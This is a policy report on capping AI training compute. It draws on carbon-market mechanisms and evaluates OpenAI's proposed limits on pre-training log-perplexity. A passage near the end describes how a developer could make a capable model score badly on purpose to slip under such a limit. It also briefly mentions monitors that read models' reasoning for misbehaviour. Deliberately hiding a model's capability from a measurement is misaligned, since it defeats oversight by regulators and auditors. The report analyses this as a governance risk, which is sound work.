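national cancellation = tonnes saved × 0.76 × 0.76

The two units' combined 1.19 million tonnes gives 687,000 allowances. But Germany would cancel that number only if companies held at least 1,096 million allowances at the end of 2025. If they held between 833 million and 1,096 million, it would cancel none, because in that range the reserve takes in every extra allowance. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) put the figure at 1,023 million, less than 7% below the upper threshold, so under the notice Germany should cancel nothing for 2024's savings.

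The German notice treats every allowance the reserve absorbs as cancelled, which may no longer be true. In October 2026, European negotiators provisionally agreed to let the reserve hold 700 million allowances before cancelling any, up from 400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. The Commission's figures imply that the reserve will hold about 647 million allowances in January 2027. If the new limit is in force by then, the reserve will cancel none of them, and some could return to the market later. Germany would then have left allowances uncancelled because it counted them as cancelled by the reserve, which had only stored them.

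These national cancellations have been small. The 514,000 allowances were about 0.5% of what Germany had planned to auction in 2025. Across the EU, the European Commission counts 739,044 allowances cancelled under the same article from 2013 to 2025, compared with 19.6 billion tonnes of emissions. Germany has since notified the Commission of 14 more plants that closed in 2024, so its cancellations may grow.

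Germany's experience is good evidence that officials can estimate savings, subtract what another mechanism has removed and cancel the difference. The effect on emissions can't be observed directly, so the evidence for it is weak. Germany also took until late 2025 to cancel allowances for savings from 2023. In a compute market, a spare allowance could produce nine times as much capability after a two-year delay if training efficiency tripled annually. A compute regulator would therefore need to retire allowances based on an early estimate and correct the number later.

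### Ways to retire allowances

Suppose officials expect a new rule to save 10 units under a cap of 100, but it saves only 6. The resulting cap would depend on which of three ways they used to retire allowances.

| Instrument | Resulting cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary retirement | Anywhere up to 100 | Whoever retires an allowance bears the cost |
| Cut when the other rule is adopted | 90 | The forecast may be wrong |
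| Formula that cancels half the measured savings | 97 | The cut comes late |

Voluntary retirement needs little new law, since any holder can give up an allowance without using it. But the holder pays for a benefit that everyone shares, so few are likely to retire allowances for safety alone. A rich developer might do so to hurt its competitors, because each retired allowance makes the others more expensive. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting governments retire allowances freely but requiring developers to get approval for large retirements.

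The simplest solution that Gerlagh and colleagues propose is to lower the cap when the other rule is adopted. Governments would match each policy that reduces demand with a proportionate cut in future supply. Developers would learn about both at once and there would be no delay, but the size of the cut would depend on a forecast, which could be wrong. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce* describes the Dutch minimum carbon price for electricity, which was planned to rise from €14.90 a tonne in 2022 to €31.90 in 2030. In mid-2024 the European carbon price was already higher, so the minimum had no effect. A regulator that had retired allowances in advance would have tightened the cap for savings that never happened.

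Using a formula avoids that mistake because the cap falls only after the savings have occurred, and lowering it by only part of the savings limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. Someone still has to judge what a developer would have done without the other rule. Germany makes this judgement using a model of its electricity market, but electricity is much easier to model than AI research. A developer that trains less after a licensing rule takes effect may have done so because it was short of money or waiting for better chips.

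A regulator could combine the last two methods by retiring half the expected savings immediately and correcting the number a year later. In the example, it would first retire 5 allowances. If it aimed to retire half the actual savings of 6, it would then issue 2 extra allowances, for a net cut of 3. This keeps the early cut small without requiring an accurate forecast.

### What risk weights do to total compute

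Under permits like Christoph's, which multiply each developer's compute by a risk weight, the total that developers can lawfully use is:

total compute = allowances / average weight

The average counts each developer in proportion to the compute it uses. If safety rules lead assessors to lower every weight from 1 to 0.8, 100 allowances cover 100 / 0.8 = 125 units of compute. Total risk stays the same only if the risk per unit actually fell by 20%.

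| Actual fall in risk per unit | Total risk with 125 units (100 before) |
|---|---|
| None | 125 |
| 10% | 112.5 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 30% | 87.5 |

Nobody has measured how much a given safeguard lowers the risk per unit of compute, so a regulator would have little basis for choosing a weight of 0.8 over 0.9. Errors would probably not cancel out, because a developer whose risk is underestimated gets cheaper compute and will tend to train more, while one whose risk is overestimated will train less. Suppose every developer has a true weight of 1, but assessors mistakenly give one of them 0.8. If that developer buys all 100 allowances, it can use 125 units of compute, and total risk rises by 25%. Developers would also put more effort into disputing weights that were too high than ones that were too low.

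Christoph compares his permits to banking rules that require more capital for riskier assets, and accepts that both involve trade-offs between what regulators can measure and how easily companies can game it. Bank regulators can check a risk weight against past loan losses, but an AI regulator has no comparable record for catastrophic risks.

One solution is to adjust the number of allowances whenever the average weight changes:

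allowances to issue = intended total compute × average weight

If the average weight is 0.8 and the intended total is 100 units, the regulator would issue 80 allowances. A developer that is safer than its competitors needs fewer allowances than they do for the same amount of compute, but the industry cannot train more just because its scores improved. If evidence later shows that risk has fallen, the regulator can raise the intended total as a separate decision.

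The weights could also reflect gains in capability. If a developer's new methods yield 25% more capability per FLOP, a weight of 1.25 would make 100 allowances cover only 80 units, the amount that kept capability constant in the efficiency example. This weighting would target the developers that had made the gain, whereas lowering the whole cap would also penalise those still using older methods. But it would give developers another reason to hide their improvements.

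### When announcing a future rule raises the total

A regulator might want the cap to automatically cancel more allowances when companies have saved many. Gerlagh and colleagues show how this can backfire. Companies that expect lower demand later save fewer allowances now, so the cap cancels fewer.

Their simplest model has two periods. The following example applies it to compute, using invented figures. The regulator issues 100 allowances a year. At the end of the first year, it cuts the second year's supply by half the number of allowances developers have banked. Developers would normally use 80 in the first year and bank 20. A licensing rule reduces demand by 12 units in one of the two years.

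| | Used in year 1 | Banked | Cancelled | Used in year 2 | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing rule | 80 | 20 | 10 | 110 | 190 |
| Rule takes effect in year 1 | 72 | 28 | 14 | 114 | 186 |
| Rule announced in year 1 for year 2 | 88 | 12 | 6 | 106 | 194 |

When developers learn of the later rule, the allowance price falls in both years, and the lower price raises demand by 8 units in each. Use therefore rises by 8 units in year 1 but falls by 4 in year 2, when the rule also removes 12 units. The rule raises total training by 4 units.

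The general formula for the later rule is:

rise in the total per unit of future cut = f / (h + 1 − f)

Here f is the share of banked allowances that the regulator cancels, and h is the percentage price rise needed to remove one more unit of use in the first year, divided by the percentage needed in the second. If f is 0.5 and h is 1, each unit cut from future use raises the total by a third of a unit. If f is zero, the cap is fixed and the future rule has no effect on the total.

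Gerlagh and colleagues then simulated the European carbon market year by year. A one-tonne cut announced and made in 2020 lowered total emissions by 0.97 tonnes, but a one-tonne cut announced in 2020 and made in 2048 or later raised them by 0.86 tonnes. Announcing in 2025 or 2030 did less damage, because it could not change how many allowances companies had banked in earlier years. The earlier paper *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2019) proves that under any cap that adjusts to the quantity of allowances, some reduction in demand will raise total emissions. A regulator cannot prevent this just by choosing a different trigger or cancellation rate.

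The model assumes companies foresee the market perfectly. Gerlagh and colleagues call this a strong assumption but think the mechanism still matters when foresight is imperfect. The size of the effect also depends on how long the reserve keeps taking in allowances. In their simulation it does so until 2048, but Perino and colleagues assume it stops by 2030, which would leave less time for the effect to build up. The figure of 0.86 is therefore much less certain than the direction of the effect.

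Defenders of an adjustable cap can also point out that it may still reduce the total overall. Gerlagh and colleagues believe that the reserve lowered European emissions compared with the earlier fixed cap, but that other policies can work against it. They suggest that governments either cut future supply when they announce another rule, or have the regulator cancel more allowances as the price falls. Under the second approach, announcing a rule would lead to more cancellations even if companies banked less, because the announcement lowers the price straight away.

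In the compute example, the regulator could announce on the same day both the later licensing rule and a cut of 12 in the second year's allowances. The price would not change, so developers would still use 80 in the first year and bank 20. They would then use 98 in the second year, for a total of 178, saving the full 12 units. Keeping the rule secret until it took effect would also prevent developers from reacting early, but would give them no time to prepare for licensing.

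AI developers probably look far enough ahead for this to matter, since they order chips and plan data centres years in advance. But the effect depends on developers changing how many allowances they save, which they could not do if allowances expired at the end of each year.

### A procedure for the regulator

No regulator has run such a procedure for compute. The following steps combine the three-case test with the lessons from carbon markets.

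1. When setting the cap, state whether it is meant to hold compute, capability or risk steady, and list the other rules it assumes.
2. When another rule is proposed, check that list. If the cap already assumes the rule, retire nothing unless the rule turns out stronger than expected.
3. Estimate how much the rule raises capability per FLOP, and divide the cap by that gain. Skip this step if the yearly efficiency adjustment will include the gain.
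4. Under a binding total budget, estimate how far the rule lowers demand for allowances at the current price. Allow for leakage to other developers, and subtract any allowances that step 3 or an automatic mechanism will remove. Retire all, part or none of what is left, depending on how steeply harm seems to rise near the cap.
5. Do not raise the cap for a claimed safety gain until independent evaluators have measured it. If the scheme uses risk weights, adjust the number of allowances so that lower weights do not raise the total by themselves.
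6. Announce any cut on the same day as the other rule and take it from future issues.
7. After a year, compare the estimates with the results and correct the cap within limits announced in advance.

Suppose the cap is 100 allowances, with no yearly efficiency adjustment. An efficiency standard then raises capability per FLOP by an estimated 10% and reduces demand by 8 allowances after leakage. Step 3 lowers the cap to 100 / 1.1, or about 90.9. This removes about 9.1 allowances, which is more than the 8 that developers no longer want, so step 4 removes no more.

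A year later, the measured capability gain is only 5%. With that figure, step 3 would have given a cap of about 95.2, leaving 3.2 spare allowances for step 4. If the regulator's policy is to retire half of these, it corrects the cap to 93.6 by issuing 2.7 more allowances.

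## Preventing and removing an oversupply of allowances

Even if a regulator adjusts the cap to account for every other rule, the cap won't bind if the regulator has issued too many allowances. The European Union's carbon market has had this problem twice. Its records show how a surplus builds up and how long it can last, but its remedies would have to be adapted for compute.

### How Europe's carbon market built up a surplus

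The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 with a three-year trial phase. Governments had no reliable records of what each factory and power station emitted, so they relied heavily on estimates. As Christoph notes, they issued too many allowances and the price crashed. It fell by more than half in spring 2006, when the first verified emissions figures were lower than expected, and was close to zero by the end of 2007. The surplus was only a few per cent of emissions, but companies could not carry allowances into the next phase, so any left over would become worthless.

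From 2008, companies could bank allowances for later. The recession then cut industrial output while the supply of allowances stayed the same, and by the end of 2012 companies had banked 1.75 billion, according to the European Commission. Companies could also surrender offsets, which were credits for cutting emissions in other countries, instead of allowances. The Commission counts about 1.1 billion offsets from 2008 to 2012. Each one let a company keep an allowance, so without them companies might have banked around 650 million.

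The Commission's figures also suggest that this old surplus explains the present one. From 2013 to 2025 companies emitted 19.6 billion tonnes, but only about 18.3 billion new allowances entered the market. Companies would have been 1.2 billion short without the old bank and another 500 million offsets. Instead, they ended 2025 with 1.02 billion to spare. (The subtraction is not the Commission's, and companies would probably have emitted less if they had had fewer allowances.)

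In 2015 an allowance cost well below €10 (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). Governments had postponed the sale of 900 million allowances until 2019 and 2020, which would only have delayed the surplus. Carbon Pulse's *Main takeaways from EU Council’s MSR deal* reported that member states wanted to put these allowances into a new Market Stability Reserve instead. The final law put them there, and the reserve began operating in 2019.

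### How the Market Stability Reserve works

The reserve follows a yearly cycle:

1. Around the start of June, the Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation at the end of the previous year. This is roughly the number that companies have received or bought, plus the offsets they have used, minus their emissions.
2. The Commission compares that number with the thresholds in the table below.
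3. From September to the following August, governments auction fewer allowances and put the difference in the reserve, or auction extra ones from it.
4. On 1 January, any allowances in the reserve above 400 million become permanently invalid.

| Allowances in circulation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of them |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in the amount above 833 million |
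| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

At the end of 2024 there were 1,148 million allowances in circulation, so the reserve took in 24%, or 276 million. A year later there were 1,023 million, so it is taking in 190 million. The EU has cancelled 3.2 billion allowances this way since 2023, according to the European Commission's proposal to change the rule. That is nearly three years of emissions at the 2025 level. The Dutch bank ING notes that the reserve has never released any allowances.

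The reserve has removed a very large surplus, but slowly. An allowance that nobody needed at the end of 2025 may not leave the market until August 2027, 20 months later.

The official count also leaves out allowances that could still reach the market. *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026), by the climate campaign group Sandbag, puts the total surplus at 1.9 billion allowances. This includes 486 million set aside for new factories, 117 million that governments never allocated and 400 million in the reserve. A compute regulator should count such allowances too, since a later government could issue them.

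In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances so that the reserve would have more to release if they became scarce in the 2030s. The Parliament wanted to keep cancellation but raise the threshold to 650 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*. Member states wanted to suspend cancellation until 2031 and then set the threshold at 800 million. The Parliament and member states settled on 700 million in October. The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*, but the Council still had to formally adopt it.

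A wider Commission proposal from July would halve the reserve's intake rate to 12% from 2028 and lower its other thresholds by 4% a year from 2029. In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) think the falling thresholds would help but the lower intake rate would weaken the reserve. They warn that the whole package, which also adds allowances for other purposes, could let emissions in 2040 reach twice that year's cap. They assumed that all cancellation would end, which the October deal avoided, but their estimate for 2040 does not depend on allowances in the reserve.

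The 2026 reform also shows the risk of storing surplus allowances. The Commission presented its April proposal as a response to high and volatile energy prices, according to The Brussels Times. Any government that comes under pressure to lower prices can release stored allowances. A compute regulator that wants to remove a surplus permanently should cancel it immediately.

### A price floor in the north-eastern United States

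The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in north-eastern US states, has had a minimum price since its first auctions in 2008, and the states do not sell allowances below it. Demand was much lower than the cap, largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal and oil. From late 2010 to 2012, the auction price stayed at the minimum, a little under $2 a ton, and many allowances went unsold.

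The floor kept the price from falling to zero and stopped companies from banking the unsold allowances, without anyone having to measure a surplus first. But a price of $2 a ton gave power companies little reason to cut emissions, and the cap was still far too high. The states lowered the cap by 45% in 2014, then reduced later supply further to offset the allowances that companies had already banked.

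A price floor is hard to keep in only one of two linked markets. According to The National Law Review's *UK and EU Conclude Negotiations on Linking Their Emissions Trading Systems*, the United Kingdom plans to remove its floor when UK and EU allowances become interchangeable, which both sides intend to happen in 2028. If the EU price were below the British floor, British companies could buy EU allowances instead. Countries that linked their compute markets would need a common floor for the same reason.

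### How a compute market could be oversupplied

The simplest cause of oversupply is a forecast that proves too high. Suppose developers use 100 units of compute this year and the regulator expects demand to quadruple to 400. To prevent a fifth of the expected training, it issues 320 allowances for next year. Demand reaches only 250, so developers have 70 allowances to spare. If demand then grew fast enough and supply did not, the cap would soon bind, but developers could still use the 70 allowances they had saved.

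Free allocation can also inflate supply. Bornstein and Bedi describe "grandfathering", in which each company's allocation depends on its past use:

allowances = scaling factor × past use

If the regulator set the cap at 0.8 times past use, and past use was 100, it would issue 80 allowances. But developers that expected the scheme could inflate their recorded use by running worthless jobs in the base year or reporting inference as training. If they raised recorded use to 150, the regulator would issue 120 allowances when developers needed only 100. Using a base year from before anyone expected a cap would prevent this, but developers that started later would get no allowances.

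The regulator could instead fix the total at 80 and divide it in proportion to past use. Developers that exaggerated their use would then take allowances from their rivals without raising the total. Auctions would also give developers little reason to exaggerate, because they would have to pay for the allowances they claim. Governments still give many allowances away, partly to stop companies from moving abroad. According to the Commission's figures, the EU has given away slightly more allowances than it has auctioned since 2013. AI developers could also threaten to move abroad.

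Exemptions can stop a cap from binding even if the number of allowances was right to begin with. Suppose each allowance covers one unit of training, and there are 80 allowances and demand for 100 units. The cap prevents 20 units of training. If the legislature then exempts medical models and safety research that make up 25 units, only 75 units need allowances. Developers can do all the training they had planned, and 5 allowances are left over. The regulator should therefore subtract exempt training from the budget when the legislature grants an exemption. Other rules that reduce demand for training can also stop the cap from binding.

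Offsets would be even harder to justify for compute than for carbon. A developer might earn credits by paying a foreign laboratory outside the cap not to train a model, but nobody could be sure that the laboratory would otherwise have trained it. Credits for funding safety research would allow extra training without reducing any elsewhere.

Selling extra allowances to pay for a public benefit has a similar weakness. The Commission's July proposal would auction 250 million allowances on top of the carbon cap and spend the money on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Graichen and colleagues object that the extra allowances are certain but the removals are not. In the Commission's modelling, capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air costs €251 to €518 a tonne between 2030 and 2040, which is more than Graichen and colleagues expect an allowance to sell for. If a compute regulator sold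 extra allowances to fund safety research, the extra training would also be certain, while the benefit would be less certain.

### How a regulator would notice

The clearest sign of a slack cap is an allowance price close to zero. But a price above zero does not prove that the cap is restraining anyone now, because companies may pay for allowances they expect to need later. European allowances have kept a positive price despite a surplus of more than a billion. The price is therefore easier to interpret alongside the number of saved allowances.

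| Allowance price | Saved allowances | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Growing | The cap is slack and developers expect it to stay slack |
| Well above zero | Growing | Developers expect scarcity, or someone is hoarding |
| Well above zero | Steady or shrinking | The cap is binding |

A price floor hides the first pattern because the price cannot fall below the floor, so the regulator should watch for unsold allowances at its auctions instead. Companies normally save some allowances as a margin for error. In its carbon market, the EU treats a total of 400 million to 833 million saved allowances as acceptable.

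A surplus can also mean that the cap worked. The economists Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner pointed out in 2008 that part of Europe's first surplus probably came from companies cutting emissions in response to the price. In a compute market, the regulator could ask developers to file their training plans before the cap took effect, then check which runs they cancelled, shrank or postponed. If every planned run went ahead at full size and on time, the cap changed nothing. Developers might exaggerate their plans to make the cap appear to bind, so the regulator should also check their chip orders and electricity contracts from the same period.

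### What saved allowances can do later

Suppose that each year developers want 100 units of training and the regulator issues 120 allowances. Developers save 20 allowances in each of the first three years, then use all their allowances in the fourth. Efficiency triples each year, and the last column measures effective compute from the first year.

| Year | Issued | Used | Saved at year's end | Effective compute used |
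|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 40 | 300 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 900 |
| 4 | 120 | 180 | 0 | 4,860 |

The 60 saved allowances let developers train 180 units in the fourth year, 50% more than that year's cap. An allowance saved from the first year supports 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective compute in the fourth. If developers had used each year's spare allowances in the year they were issued, the allowances would have supported 20 + 60 + 180 = 260 units of effective compute. In the fourth year, the same allowances support 60 × 27 = 1,620 units.

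A saved carbon allowance does not grow in this way. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 2012, so banking allowances delays the damage but hardly changes its size.

Saved allowances can also cancel out a later cut. Suppose that in the fourth year the regulator issues 40 allowances instead of 120, to offset one year's gain in efficiency. With the 60 they have saved, developers can still train with 100 units of compute, as they did the year before, so the cut has no effect that year. Each unit also produces three times as much capability. Without a per-run ceiling, one rich developer could also buy all 60 saved allowances for a single model.

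There are good reasons to let developers bank some allowances for later years. A run planned for December may slip into January, and without banking the developer would lose the allowances it had bought for that run. Banking also discourages developers from using up spare allowances on poor projects at the end of the year, and it avoids the kind of price collapse that Europe's carbon market had in 2007. When developers bank allowances, they postpone training, which gives safety researchers more time.

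It is hard to predict how many allowances developers would save under a binding cap. An allowance becomes more useful each year, which gives developers a reason to wait, but those that wait may lose customers to rivals that train now. The risk of a large build-up of saved allowances is greatest under a slack cap, because developers give up almost nothing by saving them.

### Comparing the remedies

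The next table applies each remedy to the same example and shows the most training that developers could do in the fourth year.

| Remedy | Units possible in year 4 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | |
| Allowances expire a year after the year of issue | 180 | Developers use the oldest ones first |
| Regulator cancels 24% of the saved total each year | 156 | It works slowly |
| Saved allowances lose two-thirds of their value each year | 130 | The rate depends on an estimate of efficiency |
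| Developers may save only 10% of their yearly use | 130 | They may hide savings in other companies |
| Allowances expire at the end of each year | 120 | Delayed runs lose their allowances |
| Price floor, with unsold allowances cancelled | 120 | Developers may buy extra to save |

Under the rule in the second row, no allowance would ever expire, and the bank would grow as if there were no rule, because developers would use their oldest allowances first. In the second year they would use the 20 old allowances and 80 new ones, and save 40 new ones. In the third year they would use those 40 and save 60 from that year's issue. An expiry rule works only if allowances expire very soon after they are issued, or if demand is low enough for old allowances to pile up.

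A yearly discount avoids this problem because it applies to saved allowances of any age. In the example, the bank would be worth only 9.6 units in the fourth year, which would support the same 260 units of effective compute as using the spare allowances immediately. If efficiency grew sixfold a year while the discount assumed threefold growth, each saved allowance would still support more effective compute every year, but by a factor of two instead of six. A regulator that lowers the cap each year for efficiency should apply the same reduction to saved allowances. Developers would object that this takes away something they paid for, so legislators should set out the rule in law before the first auction.

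A simplified version of the European reserve, with no thresholds or delay, cancels about 24 units of the surplus by the fourth year. A regulator could cancel a larger share, but a rule triggered by saved allowances can backfire when developers anticipate it, as Gerlagh and colleagues found in simulations.

Auctions make a price floor possible, but they do not remove a surplus by themselves. The floor stops only the purchases that developers think are worth less than the minimum price. If developers expected to want 180 units in the fourth year, they might buy all 120 allowances every year and save the extra ones. The minimum would also be hard to choose, because nobody knows what an allowance is worth until trading begins. A fixed floor would weaken over time. If it stayed at $1 million per allowance while efficiency tripled in a year, the minimum cost of a unit of effective compute would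 fall by two-thirds.

For compute, auctions with a price floor and a yearly discount on unused allowances look like the best combination. The floor limits the surplus at the point of sale, the discount keeps any remaining surplus from growing in power, and both work without officials first having to notice a surplus. Letting allowances keep their full value for a grace period of a few months would protect delayed training runs.

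### Why a price ceiling can end the limit

Developers facing a high allowance price will probably ask for a price ceiling. A government can guarantee one only by selling as many extra allowances as developers want at that price. Suppose the budget is 80 units and the ceiling is $10 million an allowance. A better training method then makes compute more valuable, and at $10 million developers want 130 units. The regulator has to issue 50 extra allowances, so the budget no longer limits training compute. The ceiling price now works like a tax, with the same risk that training expands just when it has become more dangerous.

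European carbon markets release a limited number of extra allowances when prices rise sharply. The EU's second market, which will cover heating and road transport from 2028, does so if the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026) reports that this market can release up to 80 million a year from a reserve of 600 million. In the main market, a price of 2.4 times its recent average triggers an automatic release of 75 million, according to S&P Global. The price can keep rising after these releases, so companies get some relief from a sudden increase but no guaranteed maximum price.

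A compute regulator could make the limit stricter by taking the reserve out of the original budget. It might sell 72 of the 80 allowances and keep 8 to release if the price rose sharply, so total training could never exceed 80 units that year. Unreleased allowances should lose value at the same rate as the allowances developers save. Otherwise, releasing them several years later could support far more effective compute than the regulator intended.

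### When rich developers hoard allowances

When allowances are scarce rather than oversupplied, a rich developer could buy ones it does not need so that its rivals cannot train. Suppose it buys 20 spare allowances at $10 million each, for a total of $200 million. The purchase pays off if it keeps a competitor out of the market and protects $500 million in profit. If the developer can bank the allowances and later sell them at the same price, its real cost is only the interest, about $20 million a year at 10%.

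Expiry dates and discounts make hoarding more expensive. If the 20 allowances expired at the end of the year, the developer would lose the full $200 million. That is still less than the $500 million that hoarding protects, so the richest companies might hoard anyway. The regulator also needs rules on how many allowances one company can hold.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative limits each bidder, together with its affiliates, to a quarter of the allowances in an auction. Under a compute budget of 80 units a year, the same rule would let a developer buy only 20 units a year at auction. A developer that wanted to train a 50-unit model would have to buy the rest from other companies, even if it did not intend to hoard allowances. A limit on unused allowances would interfere less with large runs. For example, a developer might have to sell any unused allowances above 10% of its yearly use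 within three months of the end of the year.

Free allocation can make the exclusion of newcomers worse, because companies that trained a great deal in the past receive the most allowances. A newcomer gets nothing under grandfathering because it has no past use. It also gets nothing under the benchmark formula that Bornstein and Bedi propose to help smaller companies, because its current output is zero. Auctions at least let a newcomer bid, though an established developer may outbid it.

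The regulator could set aside some allowances for newcomers to buy at the average auction price. If it set aside 8 of the 80 and newcomers wanted only 3, the other 5 would go unclaimed. Europe's set-aside for new factories has become part of its surplus, and Sandbag expects the unclaimed allowances to reach the market eventually. A compute regulator could avoid this by cancelling the unclaimed 5 at the end of the year.

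## Limits based on prediction error, research speed or estimated risk

Better algorithms let companies train more capable models under a fixed compute cap, so researchers and AI companies have proposed limiting other things, alongside compute or instead of it. A rule could limit how well a model predicts text, how quickly a company uses new models to build their successors, or how much danger a company's work creates. No government appears to have tried any of these limits on AI, so the evidence consists of theoretical work, argument and the figures that companies publish about their own models.

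### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction error

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed shared limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers could exceed a limit only after reaching a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and developers usually report its logarithm:

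log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and n the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77. A better model that gives them 60%, 30% and 80% scores 0.65, and one that predicts every token with certainty scores 0. A lower score is better, so the limit would be a score that no new model may go below.

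The table gives OpenAI's published values. The third column is calculated from them, assuming they use natural logarithms, and shows the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gives to the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
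| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities he cannot name |

Small steps in prediction error compound over a passage. A model at 0.69 gives a typical 100-token passage about 1,100 times the probability that a model at 0.76 does. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

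All these values measure how well the models predict OpenAI's own internal code, so other developers cannot compare them with scores on ordinary text. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation from recent progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports publishing the scores, accepts that the scores fall as models improve. But he doubts that this proves the lower score caused the jump in mathematics, because everything about the models was improving at once.

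### What it adds to a FLOP count

A FLOP count measures the compute used to train a model, whereas log-perplexity measures the result of pre-training. Suppose the log-perplexity limit is 0.75 and a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach it. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed by a factor of six, the developer reaches 0.75 after about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has to stop. Under a compute cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could keep training past 0.75 up to the cap, unless the regulator had lowered it. A log-perplexity limit therefore needs no yearly estimate of pre-training efficiency, which researchers have struggled to measure.

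The disadvantage is that a developer can only forecast the score before training. Scaling laws give a good forecast when the developer repeats familiar methods at a larger size. They are least reliable for new methods, which are the main reason to use this measure. The developer can test the model at intervals and stop as it nears the limit, but it learns the final score only when training ends. If that score is past the limit, a forbidden model already exists. Pachocki does not raise this problem, which is an inference from how training works.

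He does name four other problems. Developers use different test data, the score does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not reflect gains made after pre-training, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

### Whether scores are comparable

Developers use different test data and split text into tokens differently. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. More tokens mean a lower prediction error per token, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit.

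Suppose two models predict the same 600-byte passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. If one model cuts the passage into 150 tokens, it scores 0.8. If the other cuts it into 200, it scores 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would forbid only the second. Dividing by the length of the passage removes the difference:

bits per byte = 120 / (600 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29 for both

Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that they were not proposing a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy to make. Manheim agrees that a rule could include the adjustment, but thinks a developer acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair.

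One comparison between companies already exists. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft as reporting that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way. But Microsoft had special access to OpenAI's data, and Suleyman suggested that other companies might need to measure in bits per byte and use different test sets.

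According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. However, this limit would give developers a reason to remove anything similar to the test from their pre-training data, which is the opposite of the usual problem of developers training on the questions. If the test consisted of computer code, for instance, a developer could leave some programming languages for post-training.

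Even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not correct for a change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test the models on.

### Progress that the score misses

OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the same limit would now restrict developers much more.

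Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity score. He thinks pre-training creates abilities and later training brings them out. He says GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. If he is right, a log-perplexity limit restricts the abilities that post-training can bring out, though developers may take years to exhaust those in existing models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build more capable AI without breaking the limit.

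Some text is impossible to predict with certainty, so the best possible score is above zero. This floor is unknown, which makes it hard to choose successive limits. With a hypothetical floor of 0.5, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable error, but with a floor of 0.65 it would remove 64%. Pachocki also expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, lowering the limit in equal steps would allow increasingly large gains in capability.

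### Deliberately bad scores and unused discoveries

A developer could also make a capable model score badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Even a less extreme version could defeat a limit. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in ten billion to 1% of the tokens that appear. Each of those tokens adds about 23 to the total, and the average rises by about 0.22. A model that would have scored 0.76 now scores 0.98, almost the same as GPT-3.5. (These figures are invented to show the size of the effect.)

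Auditors would easily notice that trick, because they could read the training code and data or train the model briefly to recover the hidden abilities. It is harder to decide whether a choice with an ordinary purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, counts as cheating. Manheim still thinks that pre-training perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures.

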